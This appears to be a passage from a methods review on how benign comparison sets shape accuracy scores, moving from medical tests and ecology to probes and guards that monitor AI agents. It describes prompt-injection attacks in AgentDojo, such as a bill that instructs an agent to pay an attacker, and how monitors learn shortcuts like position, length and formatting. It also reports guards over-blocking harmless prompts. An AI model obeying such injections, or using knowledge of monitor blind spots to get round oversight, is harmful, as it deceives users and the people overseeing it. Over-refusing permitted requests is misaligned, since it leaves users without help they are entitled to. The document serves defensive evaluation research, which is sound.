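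Controls who have similar diseases can make a test look worse than it is in practice. Suppose a test has an AUROC of 0.99 against healthy volunteers, 0.95 against patients with unrelated complaints and 0.75 against patients with similar diseases. If a fifth of the disease-free patients whom doctors test have a similar disease and the rest have unrelated complaints, the AUROC in practice is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. A study with healthy controls would overstate that by 0.08, and a study with only similar diseases would understate it by 0.16. A benign set made up entirely of hard negatives would likewise understate a misuse classifier's performance in deployment.

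Rutjes and colleagues accept that separately recruited groups can be useful in the early investigation of a new test. For an overall evaluation, they want a study with such groups to imitate a single-gate study as closely as possible. One way is to draw both groups from the same source. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) did this in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, using 1,295 consecutive patients suspected of having a blood clot in the leg.

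### When a spectrum effect becomes a bias

Error rates that vary between groups do not always mislead the person reading the result. Elie and Coste examined data on 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test and then a more thorough examination, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Some women had come for routine screening, and others were at a referral clinic because an earlier smear had looked abnormal.

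| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Share with precancerous changes or cancer | 5% | 62% |
| TPR | 70% | 93% |
| FPR | 6% | 40% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 12.3 | 2.3 |

The healthy women at the clinic were in effect hard negatives, because their earlier smears had caused concern. They made up about 12% of all the healthy women, but these rates imply that they accounted for roughly half of the false alarms.

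The positive likelihood ratio is the TPR divided by the FPR. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by this number. The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), does the same for negative results. Elie and Coste use "spectrum effect" for any difference in TPR or FPR between groups, and "spectrum bias" only if the likelihood ratios differ as well. A doctor who applied the average ratio to a woman at the referral clinic would overestimate her risk after a positive smear. Age affected the error rates in the routine readings, but Elie and Coste found no effect of age on the likelihood ratios after adjusting for other factors.

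The distinction is a matter of degree, because the two likelihood ratios together determine both error rates. If either rate changes, at least one ratio must change, even if the change is too small to detect. But sometimes only one ratio matters for a decision. Suppose a misuse classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.9% on English prompts, and 60% and 0.6% on German ones. The positive likelihood ratio is 100 in both languages, so if misuse is equally common in both, a reviewer can treat English and German flags alike. Someone estimating how much misuse gets through needs to treat the two languages separately, because the classifier misses 10% of misuse in English and 40% in German.

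Part of the difference between the two groups of women came from the people reading the smears. When pathologists reread the smears without knowing the women's history, and settled disagreements by consensus, the FPR fell from 40% to 23% at the clinic and rose from 6% to 8% in routine screening.

### A case where the control groups hardly mattered

The size of the bias varies, so dividing every DOR from a study with a separate control group by three would not reliably correct for it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, pooled studies of a rapid test for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria in samples from the spine. Their main analysis covered nine studies, and they then removed four that they classed as having separate control groups.

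| | All nine studies | Five remaining studies |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 77% (66% to 86%) | 80% (59% to 92%) |
| 1 − FPR | 100% (99% to 100%) | 99% (96% to 100%) |
| DOR | 213 (89 to 509) | 280 (69 to 1,130) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The DOR rose slightly when Ye and colleagues removed those studies, but it should have fallen if the control groups had made the test look more accurate than it is. They conclude that the control groups made no material difference.

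A plausible reason for this is that the test responds to bacterial DNA, which people without tuberculosis should not have in their spines, whether they are healthy or have another spinal disease. A test that directly detects the cause of a disease is less likely to give false positives for similar diseases than one that detects its symptoms. Most misuse classifiers are probably closer to a test for symptoms, because they can use only the words of a request and not the purpose behind it.

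The evidence is weak, though. The interval for the five remaining studies is so wide that it includes 71, a third of the original DOR. In their table, Ye and colleagues describe the participants in two of the four excluded studies as patients with suspected tuberculosis, so the controls in those studies may not have been very different from ordinary patients. The result is a good reason to measure the effect of the comparison group for each test, but it doesn't show that the effect is usually small.

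### Why a bigger map raises AUROC

Ecologists use species distribution models to predict where a plant or animal lives. A model combines sightings of the species with data such as rainfall and temperature, and scores how suitable each location on a map is. Reliable records of absence are rare, so modellers usually compare the sightings with background points, which are locations drawn from the study region, typically at random.

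This makes the AUROC depend on how much the map covers. *AUC* (Lobo, Jiménez-Valverde and Real, 2008) gives the example of a species present at 10 sites and absent from 90. A model predicts that the species lives at 20 sites, including all 10 where it does. The model has found every presence and correctly ruled out 80 of the 90 absences, which looks excellent, but half of the sites it picked are wrong.

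Suppose an ecologist now extends the map to include 900 desert sites where the species could not survive, and the model correctly predicts its absence from all of them. The share of absences that the model gets right rises from 89% to 99%, and the AUROC of its yes-or-no predictions rises from 0.944 to 0.995, but half of the sites where it predicts the species are still wrong. Adding everyday prompts to a misuse classifier's benign set can likewise raise these scores without making the classifier's flags any more accurate.

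Lobo and colleagues conclude that ecologists should not use AUROC to compare models that cover different areas, or models of species that occupy different shares of the same area. Rare species often seem easier to predict than widespread ones. Lobo and colleagues suspect that this is an artefact, because most of the map is nothing like a rare species' habitat. Comparisons between categories of misuse need the same caution. A classifier for requests about one obscure toxin may have a higher AUROC against ordinary traffic than a classifier for fraud, simply because ordinary traffic contains many messages about money and almost none about toxins.

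They recommend against using AUROC for these models at all. Jiménez-Valverde (2026), in *The environmental representativeness effect in species distribution model evaluation without absence data*, objects less strongly to its dependence on context. He considers this normal for a measure of how well a model separates two groups, but says it makes results from different places hard to compare.

In 2013, he and his colleagues published a simulation showing that the mix of scores alone can change a well-calibrated model's AUROC. His new simulation adds background points. The AUROC was 0.930 in one simulated landscape and 0.909 in another when he used true absences, but the second landscape had the higher AUROC when he used background points.

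Contamination explains the change of order. Background points include places where the species lives, just as unlabelled traffic includes misuse. The species occupies about half of the first landscape but only about 27% of the second, which is mostly unsuitable land. The contamination formula, (1 − *c*)*A* + *c*/2, therefore gives an AUROC of about 0.72 for the first and 0.80 for the second. Misuse is normally too rare in unlabelled traffic to distort AUROC this much, but a benign set drawn from prompts that an earlier filter flagged could easily contain enough misuse to do so.

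### Comparison points with the same bias as the sightings

Random background points cause another problem, because people tend to record wildlife near roads and towns. Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009), in *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models*, point out that if the roads in a region follow ridges, a model will associate the species with ridges because observers go there, even if the species lives everywhere.

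Ecologists have proposed taking the comparison points from a target group, a broad set of species that people record in the same way. For a songbird, these would be all the places where someone recorded any bird. Observers' habits, such as staying near roads, affect both sets of records alike, so being near a road no longer distinguishes the songbird's locations from the rest. The remaining differences reflect what sets that species apart from other birds.

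Phillips and colleagues tried this on 226 species from six regions, using four modelling methods. They trained each model twice, once with random background points and once with target-group background points, then tested it on independent surveys that had recorded both presence and absence. The choice of background points mattered at least as much as the choice of method. With target-group background, the average AUROC of Maxent, one of the better methods, rose from 0.728 to 0.757, and the other three methods gained about as much or slightly more.

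Target-group background helped most where the sightings were most biased. In Ontario, where most records come from the populous south, Maxent's AUROC for the golden-crowned kinglet was 0.34 with random background points. That was worse than chance because the bird is widespread and the model mainly predicted where observers had been. Target-group background raised the AUROC to 0.84. In South America, it did not improve Maxent's average AUROC.

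Removing the bias may not be the only reason the models improved. Most of the test surveys covered places similar to those in the sightings, so target-group background also focused training on the kinds of places used in the test. Phillips and colleagues think that this helped three of the four methods, but that removing the bias is enough to explain Maxent's improvement.

Their most useful result for evaluators came when they scored the same Maxent models again, comparing presences with random background points instead of surveyed absences. The ranking reversed, and the models trained on random background now had the higher average AUROC, 0.820 against 0.717, although they were worse at predicting where the species lived. The test sites had much the same geographical bias as the sightings, so models that had learned that bias scored higher.

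An evaluation of a misuse classifier can go wrong in the same way if all its positives come from hired testers and all its negatives come from customer logs. A classifier that recognises the testers' writing style would then score better than one that recognises misuse. The evaluation would reveal this only if it included negatives from hired testers too.

Evaluators who collect negatives by the same route must still decide how broad the set should be. Phillips and colleagues suggest choosing test sites to suit the model's purpose. For a mountain species, a test with many lowland sites would mostly measure whether the model can tell mountains from lowlands. That doesn't help someone who wants to know which part of a mountain range the species prefers.

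### Decoy molecules and the rule that selected them

Chemists looking for new drugs use software to rank large collections of molecules by how likely they are to bind to a particular protein. To test the software, they need molecules that bind, called actives, and molecules that don't. Laboratories publish far more about actives, so benchmark builders add decoys, molecules they presume do not bind.

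Random decoys make the test too easy. If the actives are larger than average, a program can do well just by ranking molecules by weight. The benchmark DUD-E (Directory of Useful Decoys, Enhanced) therefore matches its decoys to the actives on simple properties such as molecular weight, electric charge and the number of hydrogen bonds that a molecule can form. The decoys also need to be unlikely to bind to the target protein. Molecules with similar structures often bind to the same protein, so DUD-E uses decoys whose structures differ from those of the actives.

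Chemists later found that neural networks trained on DUD-E could separate actives from decoys about as well without the protein in the input as with it. A network can't judge whether a molecule fits a protein it has no data on, so it must have relied on differences between the two groups of molecules. Matching had removed the differences that the builders listed, but their second rule for selecting decoys had added another that the networks could pick up.

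Someone who writes harmless look-alikes of misuse prompts could make the same mistake. To make sure they are harmless, the writer might give each one an explicit innocent purpose, such as a school assignment. A classifier could then score well by checking whether the prompt mentions a purpose. An evaluator can test for this as the chemists did, by removing the information that should determine whether a prompt is harmful and seeing whether the classifier's performance drops.

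### How misuse classifiers differ

Misuse is much rarer than most diseases that doctors test for. In Elie and Coste's screening group, about 5% of the women had the condition, and a positive smear raised the probability to about 41%. If 1 request in 10,000 is misuse, a flag with the smear's likelihood ratio of 12.3 raises the probability to only 0.12%. At a base rate this low, a small group of hard negatives that would hardly matter in a clinic can greatly reduce precision.

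Misuse labels are also less certain than medical diagnoses. Medical reference standards are imperfect, and the choice between them can matter more than the choice of controls. Ye and colleagues mainly used standards that combine several kinds of evidence, such as tissue samples, scans and response to treatment. When they relied only on growing the bacteria in a laboratory, the apparent FPR rose from almost zero to 38%, which they attribute largely to real infections that the culture missed. But a doctor who doubts a culture result can examine the tissue or see whether the patient responds to tuberculosis drugs. No similar check can establish whether the person who asked how the Equifax breach worked was a student or an attacker, so two careful labellers may disagree about the same request indefinitely.

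Finally, users respond to the classifier, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance because a scanner has become good at finding it. A person whose request is refused can reword it to look like a student's question. A harmless security analyst who keeps getting blocked may start adding explanations or avoid the words that seem to cause trouble. Both the positives and the hard negatives can therefore change after deployment, and a benign set that matched the traffic in the first month may no longer match it a year later.

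## Experiments that change the comparison inputs

To isolate the effect of the benign reference set, an experimenter has to swap only the negatives and keep the classifier and the positives fixed. Few studies of misuse classifiers do this. Many also retrain the classifier or change the positives, so a fall in AUROC could come from any of these changes.

### One probe, several sets of negatives

Kale and Vishwanath come close to the ideal design. They tested probes for prompt injection on six open models from four families, with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The models acted as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel site, and called tools to carry out tasks such as paying a bill. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 runs per model, including some without an attack.

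The probe reads the model's activations just before the agent acts. A moment is positive if the agent has just read a tool output that contains an attacker's request. In the usual evaluation, the negatives are the other moments of the attacked runs. Some come before the attack, and others come after it, when the agent is reading an ordinary file. Positives and negatives therefore differ in whether the agent has just read an attack, but also in how far the run has progressed and how much text the agent has just read.

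To remove these differences, Kale and Vishwanath scored each probe on five versions of the same moment, including the clean twin and look-alike introduced earlier. Suppose the agent has just opened a bill:

- In the *real attack*, the bill contains a formatted block, signed with the user's name, that tells the agent to send money to the attacker.
- In the *plain-text attack*, the bill contains the same request without the block around it.
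- In the *clean twin*, the bill contains no attack.
- In the *harmless look-alike*, the block is there, but it only announces that a meeting has moved.
- In the *harmless instruction*, the bill contains a plain sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

A good probe would flag the two attacks and nothing else. For four of the models, Kale and Vishwanath also checked how well the twins matched by inserting the attacks into attack-free runs. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the result was identical to the attacked prompt, so the attack was the only difference between the twins.

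Probes trained by the standard method were first tested on new tasks in the same four applications. The median AUROC across the six models was 0.99 against the usual negatives and 0.87 against clean twins. The drop varied widely between models. The probe on gpt-oss-20b still had an AUROC of 0.95 against twins, and it caught 90% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 5% of twins. The probe on Qwen3.5-9B had an AUROC of 0.80 and caught 7% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

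At the default threshold of 0.5, the median probe wrongly flagged 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions. This is compatible with an AUROC of 0.87, because the probes usually scored an attack higher than a twin but scored both above 0.5.

### Scoring well without reading the text

To find out how much of an AUROC comes from differences such as position and length, one can build a classifier that uses only those features. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the number of earlier messages, and three are lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs.

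In the usual test, this metadata baseline had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, almost as high as the probes. The position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86, and the lengths accounted for the rest, because an attack usually makes the tool output longer. The baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins, which come at the same position as the attacks, and to between 0.59 and 0.65 against look-alikes, which also add about as much text.

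The idea comes from *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), in which Li, Fan and Zhuang studied an agent that operates websites from screenshots. They replayed 80 recorded tasks and inserted one of three attacks into one step of each: a banner drawn on the screenshot, a hidden element in the page's text or a line in a tool's output. A probe on the agent's activations had an AUROC of 0.998 for the banners, 0.705 for the hidden elements and 0.771 for the tool outputs.

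The metadata baseline had an AUROC of 1.000 for both kinds of text attack because one of its four inputs was the difference in length between the prompt and the clean version of the same step. That difference is zero for every clean step and positive for every step with added text, so it separates the two perfectly on its own. A deployed monitor has no clean version to compare with, so the baseline's perfect score counts less against the probe. A banner adds almost no text to the prompt, and the baseline's AUROC for banners was only 0.614, so metadata doesn't explain the probe's 0.998.

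Li and colleagues learned more by replacing the attacker's words in the banner with harmless text, while keeping the probe, the screenshot and the banner's position, font and colour the same. The table shows how well the probe distinguished the real attacks from each replacement.

| Replacement banner | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.990 (0.970 to 1.000) |
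| Harmless command | 0.718 (0.585 to 0.867) |
| Gibberish | 0.489 (0.327 to 0.647) |

The probe distinguished attacks from empty rectangles but not from gibberish. When Li and colleagues used the gibberish banners as positives and ordinary steps as negatives, the AUROC was again 0.998. Much of the original result therefore seems to reflect the presence of text in a banner, regardless of its content.

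The experiment is small, with 20 attacks and 20 replacements per comparison and harmless commands drawn from a pool of only five. The gibberish also kept the attack's mix of characters and punctuation, so the probe may have reacted to typography. The 0.718 for harmless commands is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, but establishing that would require a larger pool of commands.

### Adding the missing negatives to the training data

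If a probe relies on position and formatting because its training negatives lack them, adding negatives that have them should help. Kale and Vishwanath tried this by adding a clean twin and a look-alike as negatives for each attack that used the formatted block. They also added every moment of the attack-free runs as negatives, and included plain-text attacks as positives so that the block would no longer indicate the label.

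The additions were small relative to the 12,457 to 18,588 negatives already in each model's training data. Each training set gained 445 to 584 twins, an equal number of look-alikes, and 611 to 779 moments from attack-free runs.

Kale and Vishwanath also switched from one linear classifier to another, an ordinary regularised logistic regression. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained it on the old data as well. The table gives medians over the six models at the default threshold, for the applications seen in training.

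| | Standard probe | New classifier, old data | New classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that fooled the agent, flagged | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| AUROC, real attacks against clean twins | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

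The new classifier accounts for some of the improvement on twins, but most of the drop in false alarms comes from the data. The probe also improved on harmless instructions, which were not in any of the training data. All three versions scored close to 1.00 on the usual test, so it shows none of these improvements.

To find out which additions mattered, Kale and Vishwanath also added them one at a time. (They used a different layer of the model here, so the figures for the old data differ slightly from those above.)

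| Added to the old data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

The second and third rows add the same number of harmless moments. Moments from other positions helped much less than twins, so the benefit came from matching the position and not just from adding more harmless moments. Twins don't contain the formatted block, so they hardly reduced the false alarms on look-alikes.

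The remedy was also specific to the format used. Some of AgentDojo's other attack templates put a short marker such as "TODO:" before the attacker's request. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices after two of these markers. The new classifier flagged 92% of these notices with the old data and still flagged 49% with matched negatives. Shire and Kim found a similar limit when they added their own curated hard negatives to a detector's training data, as the benefit did not carry over to hard negatives from outside sources.

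Filters that read only text can learn the same shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the latest tool output. It flagged 81% of look-alikes when trained with the old data and 4% when trained with the matched negatives.

### New applications and different thresholds

A monitor may have to work in a product that was not in its training data. Kale and Vishwanath therefore trained probes on two of the four applications and tested them on the other two. With matched negatives, the median probe still raised few false alarms, flagging 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, compared with 70% and 94% for the standard probe.

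Detection transferred less well to the new applications. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe with matched negatives flagged 58% of plain-text attacks, while the standard probe flagged 95%. The probe with matched negatives gave lower scores to everything in the new applications, so many attacks fell below the threshold, even though it ranked attacks against their twins slightly better than the standard probe did (0.85 against 0.78).

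On real attacks, the probe trained with matched negatives had a median AUROC of 0.92 against twins, only slightly above the standard probe's 0.90, and the benefit depended on the model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of twins, matched negatives raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% on Qwen3-8B. The share did not change on gpt-oss-20b and fell by 4 or 5 points on the two Nemotron models. Training on three applications instead of two did not help.

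The choice of threshold also changed which probe looked better. In the intended deployment, a slower second check examines whatever the probe flags, so each false alarm adds one check. Kale and Vishwanath calculated how many checks a million tool outputs would need if 1% of them contained attacks. They compared the default threshold with two others, one set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications used for training and one set to flag 1% in the application under test. The table gives the median share of successful attacks (those that fooled the agent) that each probe flagged, followed by the median number of checks.

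| Applications | Threshold | Standard probe | Matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Default (0.5) | 100%, 315,000 checks | 99%, 74,000 checks |
| Seen in training | 1% of training applications' traffic | 79%, 20,000 | 95%, 21,000 |
| Seen in training | 1% of tested application's traffic | 86%, 18,000 | 94%, 31,000 |
| New | Default (0.5) | 100%, 290,000 | 88%, 41,000 |
| New | 1% of training applications' traffic | 80%, 60,000 | 82%, 37,000 |
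| New | 1% of tested application's traffic | 87%, 23,000 | 74%, 21,000 |

In the last row, the standard probe catches more attacks for nearly the same number of checks, although it relies more on shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath explain that a threshold which flags only 1% of normal traffic is high enough to exclude most clean twins but not most successful attacks. A strict threshold can therefore hide much of the probe's reliance on shortcuts. An operator who sets the threshold on normal traffic may lose little by using a probe that did badly against twins.

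In other comparisons, the probe with matched negatives did better even at strict thresholds. In the applications seen in training, with the threshold set on their traffic, it flagged 2% of look-alikes, while the standard probe flagged 22%. The difference was much smaller on harmless instructions, where it flagged 12% and the standard probe 14%.

The differences in attacks caught are less certain because they are based on 48 to 163 successful attacks per model in the seen applications. With the same threshold, the advantage over the standard probe was statistically clear for three of six models. Much of that advantage came from the new classifier, which caught 91% of attacks with the old data but needed 45,000 checks.

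*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a similar problem in probes for harmful requests. A threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper recommends that anyone who deploys such a probe recalibrate it and measure its false-positive rate on their own data.

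### When the source gives away the label

Position, length and format vary within AgentDojo. Many test sets combine separate datasets, which lets a classifier also use an input's source as a shortcut. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to test probes for prompt injection, jailbreaks and harmful requests. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A probe that recognises the style of an Enron company email can therefore label it benign without checking for an attack.

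The dataset a prompt came from was easy to identify. Fomin trained a classifier to name it. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations of the model Llama-3.1-8B, and 96.6% of the time using a decomposition of those activations into a larger number of separate features.

Given the sizes of the datasets, a classifier that scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.97, without using the prompt's text. A probe's AUROC of 0.996 on the same collection is therefore little evidence that it can do more than identify the source dataset.

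The usual way to test a probe on such a collection is cross-validation, which divides the prompts at random into, say, five parts, and tests on each part a probe trained on the other four. Every part contains prompts from every dataset, so what the probe has learned about the sources stays useful in the test. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which works as follows:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
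2. Train the probe on all the others.
3. Score the prompts in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat for every dataset, then pool the scores and compute the AUROC.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912. On three other models, it fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

These falls reflect more than the change in the benign set. Leaving a dataset out changes the training data as well as the test, and makes the attacks unfamiliar. The probe caught only 43% of the prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, when HarmBench was not in its training data. Pooling may also exaggerate the fall, because each dataset's scores come from a different probe. Fomin notes that the best threshold varied widely between them, so an attack may score lower than a harmless prompt partly because the two probes use different scales.

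Source recognition probably doesn't explain the whole fall either. Half of the prompts in the jayavibhav dataset are malicious, so knowing the source doesn't help label them, but accuracy on it still fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Fomin identified 14 features that worked only when particular datasets were in the training data, but removing them changed the AUROC by just 0.1 points. He concludes that other features compensated, and does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

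The results for the five wholly benign datasets are more directly useful for choosing negatives. With each dataset left out of training, the false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 were:

| Benign dataset | Prompts | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (general questions) | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | 9,997 | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | 1,001 | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | 9,924 | 7.6% |
| Enron (company emails) | 10,000 | 17.4% |

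The Enron emails make up about a quarter of these prompts and produce more than 60% of the false alarms. When other Enron emails were in the training data, the FPR on the Enron test split was only 0.8%. A plausible explanation is that the remaining datasets contain emails with attacks in them, so a probe trained without Enron learns to associate emails with attacks.

The overall FPR across the five datasets was 6.8%. Adding another 30,000 prompts like Dolly's would lower it to about 4% without improving the probe. Fomin makes the same point about the gap between results on datasets included in training and results on datasets left out of it. The probe scores almost perfectly on Dolly and OpenOrca in both cases, so these sources pull the average gap towards zero and hide larger gaps on other datasets. On five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, the weighted gap was 12.5 points.

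### The same guards on easier and harder prompts

A simpler experiment tests finished classifiers on two benign sets. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a study of guards, which are classifiers that block harmful requests before they reach the main model. The study is mainly about how many of a system's refusals come from the guard and how many from the model behind it. For the guards WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, it also reports the share of harmful prompts blocked minus the share of benign prompts blocked.

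| | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 100% | 81% |
| Difference from ordinary benign prompts | 87 points | 80 points |
| Difference from hard benign prompts | 22 points | 71 points |

The differences imply that WildGuard blocked 13% of the ordinary prompts and 78% of the hard ones, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 1% and 10%. The guards and the harmful prompts stayed the same, so the change in benign prompts caused the entire drop in each guard's result, which was 65 points for WildGuard and only 9 for Llama Guard 3.

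The ranking also reverses, with WildGuard having the larger difference on ordinary prompts, by 7 points, and Llama Guard 3 on hard ones, by 49. They would tie on a mix with 12.5% hard prompts. With 100 prompts in each set, WildGuard's lead could be chance, but Llama Guard 3's is too large for that. Both benign sets come from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, so even the prompts that Zhang and colleagues class as ordinary may be harder than most real traffic.

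Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared two kinds of hard benign prompt, testing probes and other monitors on 15 open models. On familiar kinds of prompt, every monitor that read activations had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On a set of reworded prompts, Latent Guard, a published monitor, had a median AUROC of 0.62, and a linear probe with much more training data had 0.81. Most of the reworded prompts were harmful requests in disguise, though, so the drop does not show how much the benign prompts contributed to it.

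One analysis by Mishra and colleagues does isolate the benign prompts. The models already refuse some requests, so a monitor is worth adding only if it catches more harmful prompts than the model refuses at the same rate of false alarms. The team therefore counted how many benign prompts each model refused, set the monitor's threshold to flag the same number, and compared the share of harmful prompts the monitor flagged with the share the model refused.

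They did this with two kinds of benign prompt. One was a harmless question framed like a jailbreak, such as a question about Stephen Hawking's work wrapped in a fictitious system upgrade. The other was an everyday request containing an alarming word, such as one for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The table gives the median gain over the model's own refusals, in percentage points of harmful prompts caught.

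| Monitor | Both kinds | Jailbreak-style only | Alarming words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | −10.2 | −13.8 | −2.2 |
| Linear probe, 2,000 examples per class | −2.0 | −7.9 | +47.1 |
| Text-embedding classifier, same examples | +1.2 | +0.8 | +3.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +6.8 | +6.4 | +3.1 |

The linear probe appears far better than anything else when the benign set contains only prompts with alarming words, but it does worse than the model's own refusals when the set contains only jailbreak-style prompts. The probe gives most of the prompts with alarming words low scores, so its threshold can be low enough to catch many harmful requests. At that threshold, it also flags 59% of the jailbreak-style benign prompts, while the models refuse about 4% of them.

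The probe's training data offer a partial explanation. Its harmless examples came largely from benchmarks of alarming-sounding requests, much like the ones in this test. But Mishra and colleagues point out that the text-embedding classifier was trained on the same examples and did not benefit in the same way, so familiarity with such requests can't be the whole reason.

Their figures are also sensitive to a few prompts, because about 24 flagged benign prompts set each model's threshold when both kinds are combined. Language models wrote and checked the alarming prompts, and nobody reviewed them by hand.

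### Matched wording and other languages

Results from matched pairs suggest that much of what probes detect is topic and wording. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites an experiment by Schwarz (2026) that paired harmful prompts with benign ones of the same topic and form. A simple probe had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 when the harmful and benign prompts came from separate sources, but 0.590 to 0.690 on the matched pairs. Mishra and colleagues cite *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which found that probes for malicious inputs learned trigger words and failed on unfamiliar data.

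Balani and Panda asked whether a probe trained on English prompts still works in nine other languages. Their easy test compares harmful prompts with everyday instructions. Their hard test uses XSTest, a collection whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. These are some of the AUROCs for the model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
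| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On the easy test, the probe appears to work almost equally well in every language, but on the hard test it is close to guessing in Amharic. The hard negatives made almost no difference in English. Balani and Panda trained a separate probe for each test, which helps explain this result. The probe in the hard test had learned from hard English prompts, much as Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe had learned from twins. This learning carried over to French but only partly to Swahili.

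The two tests differ not only in their negatives but also in their harmful prompts and the model layer the probe reads. Poor machine translation could also blur the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts in some languages. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English. By this check, quality was about equal in Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by less than 0.04 in the other two. Translation quality therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern, although nine languages are too few to identify what does.

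### From error rates to alarms in real traffic

When an experiment changes only the negatives, as in the test of the two guards, it shows that the change in negatives caused the difference in results. It can't show how many alarms to expect in deployment, because the experimenter chose how many inputs of each kind to include.

Some matched negatives may be common in practice. Clean twins are ordinary moments in an agent's work when no attack arrives, and these occur all the time. This helps explain why the standard probes sent almost a third of all tool outputs to the second check at the default threshold. Look-alikes that copy an attack's formatting may be very rare, and harmless instructions to human readers could be anywhere in between.

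Kale and Vishwanath calculated how the number of second checks depends on the share of normal tool outputs that contain harmless instructions. With the threshold set on a new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught more attacks than the probe with matched negatives and needed about as many checks, so most operators would choose it. If half of all normal tool outputs contained a harmless instruction, however, the standard probe would need 81,000 checks per million outputs, compared with 45,000 for the probe with matched negatives. An operator with limited capacity for second checks might then prefer the probe with matched negatives, even though it catches fewer attacks.

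That share is an assumption, and AgentDojo can't be used to estimate the real one because its emails and files are synthetic. Its attacks also arrive at predictable moments and usually add text, so position and length may be less informative in real traffic. To choose between the two probes, an operator would have to sample the tool outputs its own agents read and count how many contain instructions meant for people.

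## Test sets of harmless prompts that look harmful

Many evaluators can't sample the traffic a classifier will face because the product hasn't launched or the logs are private, so they often use public test sets of hard negatives instead. Each set contains the kinds of difficult prompt its builders looked for, and search methods varied widely between sets.

### Ways of finding hard negatives

One early method was to write safe prompts that contain alarming words. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues did this by hand for XSTest (2024), which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A typical safe prompt uses "kill" to mean stopping a computer process. XSTest tests whether a classifier reacts to such words regardless of context. It is less useful for testing how a classifier handles long or ambiguous requests, because its prompts are short and a person can usually see the innocent meaning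 at once.

OR-Bench (2024) used language models to produce far more prompts than people could write. One model rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones that still sound harmful, and other models filtered out any that remained harmful, which left 80,000 prompts. The benchmark also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that leading chat models tended to refuse. The full set favours prompts that a language model can generate and that other models classify as safe. The hard subset also favours prompts that trigger the mistakes of the chat models used to select it.

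NotInject tests whether prompt injection detectors rely on individual trigger words. Its builders used a language model to generate harmless prompts containing words common in injections. According to Shire and Kim, the builders warn that the set may understate false alarms on realistic prompts from a wider range of subjects.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware's technical report on its open guard model, describes a more systematic method that starts from the misuse policy. Astroware divided its policy into 2,940 narrow subcategories, some harmful and some harmless, and generated a harmless counterpart for every harmful one. For arson, the policy lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, such as "accelerant" and "ignition point". It also lists the legitimate requests that a classifier is most likely to confuse with arson, such as questions about fire investigation. A language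 model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless version together, keeping the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible the same. The harmless version has one of nine kinds of legitimate purpose, including legal, historical and journalistic.

In Astroware, every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that serves as a matched negative. This method finds only harmless requests that resemble a harm in the policy, so it would miss other false positives, such as song lyrics that a classifier flags for no obvious reason. Astroware uses the counterparts for training, but an evaluator could build a test set in the same way.

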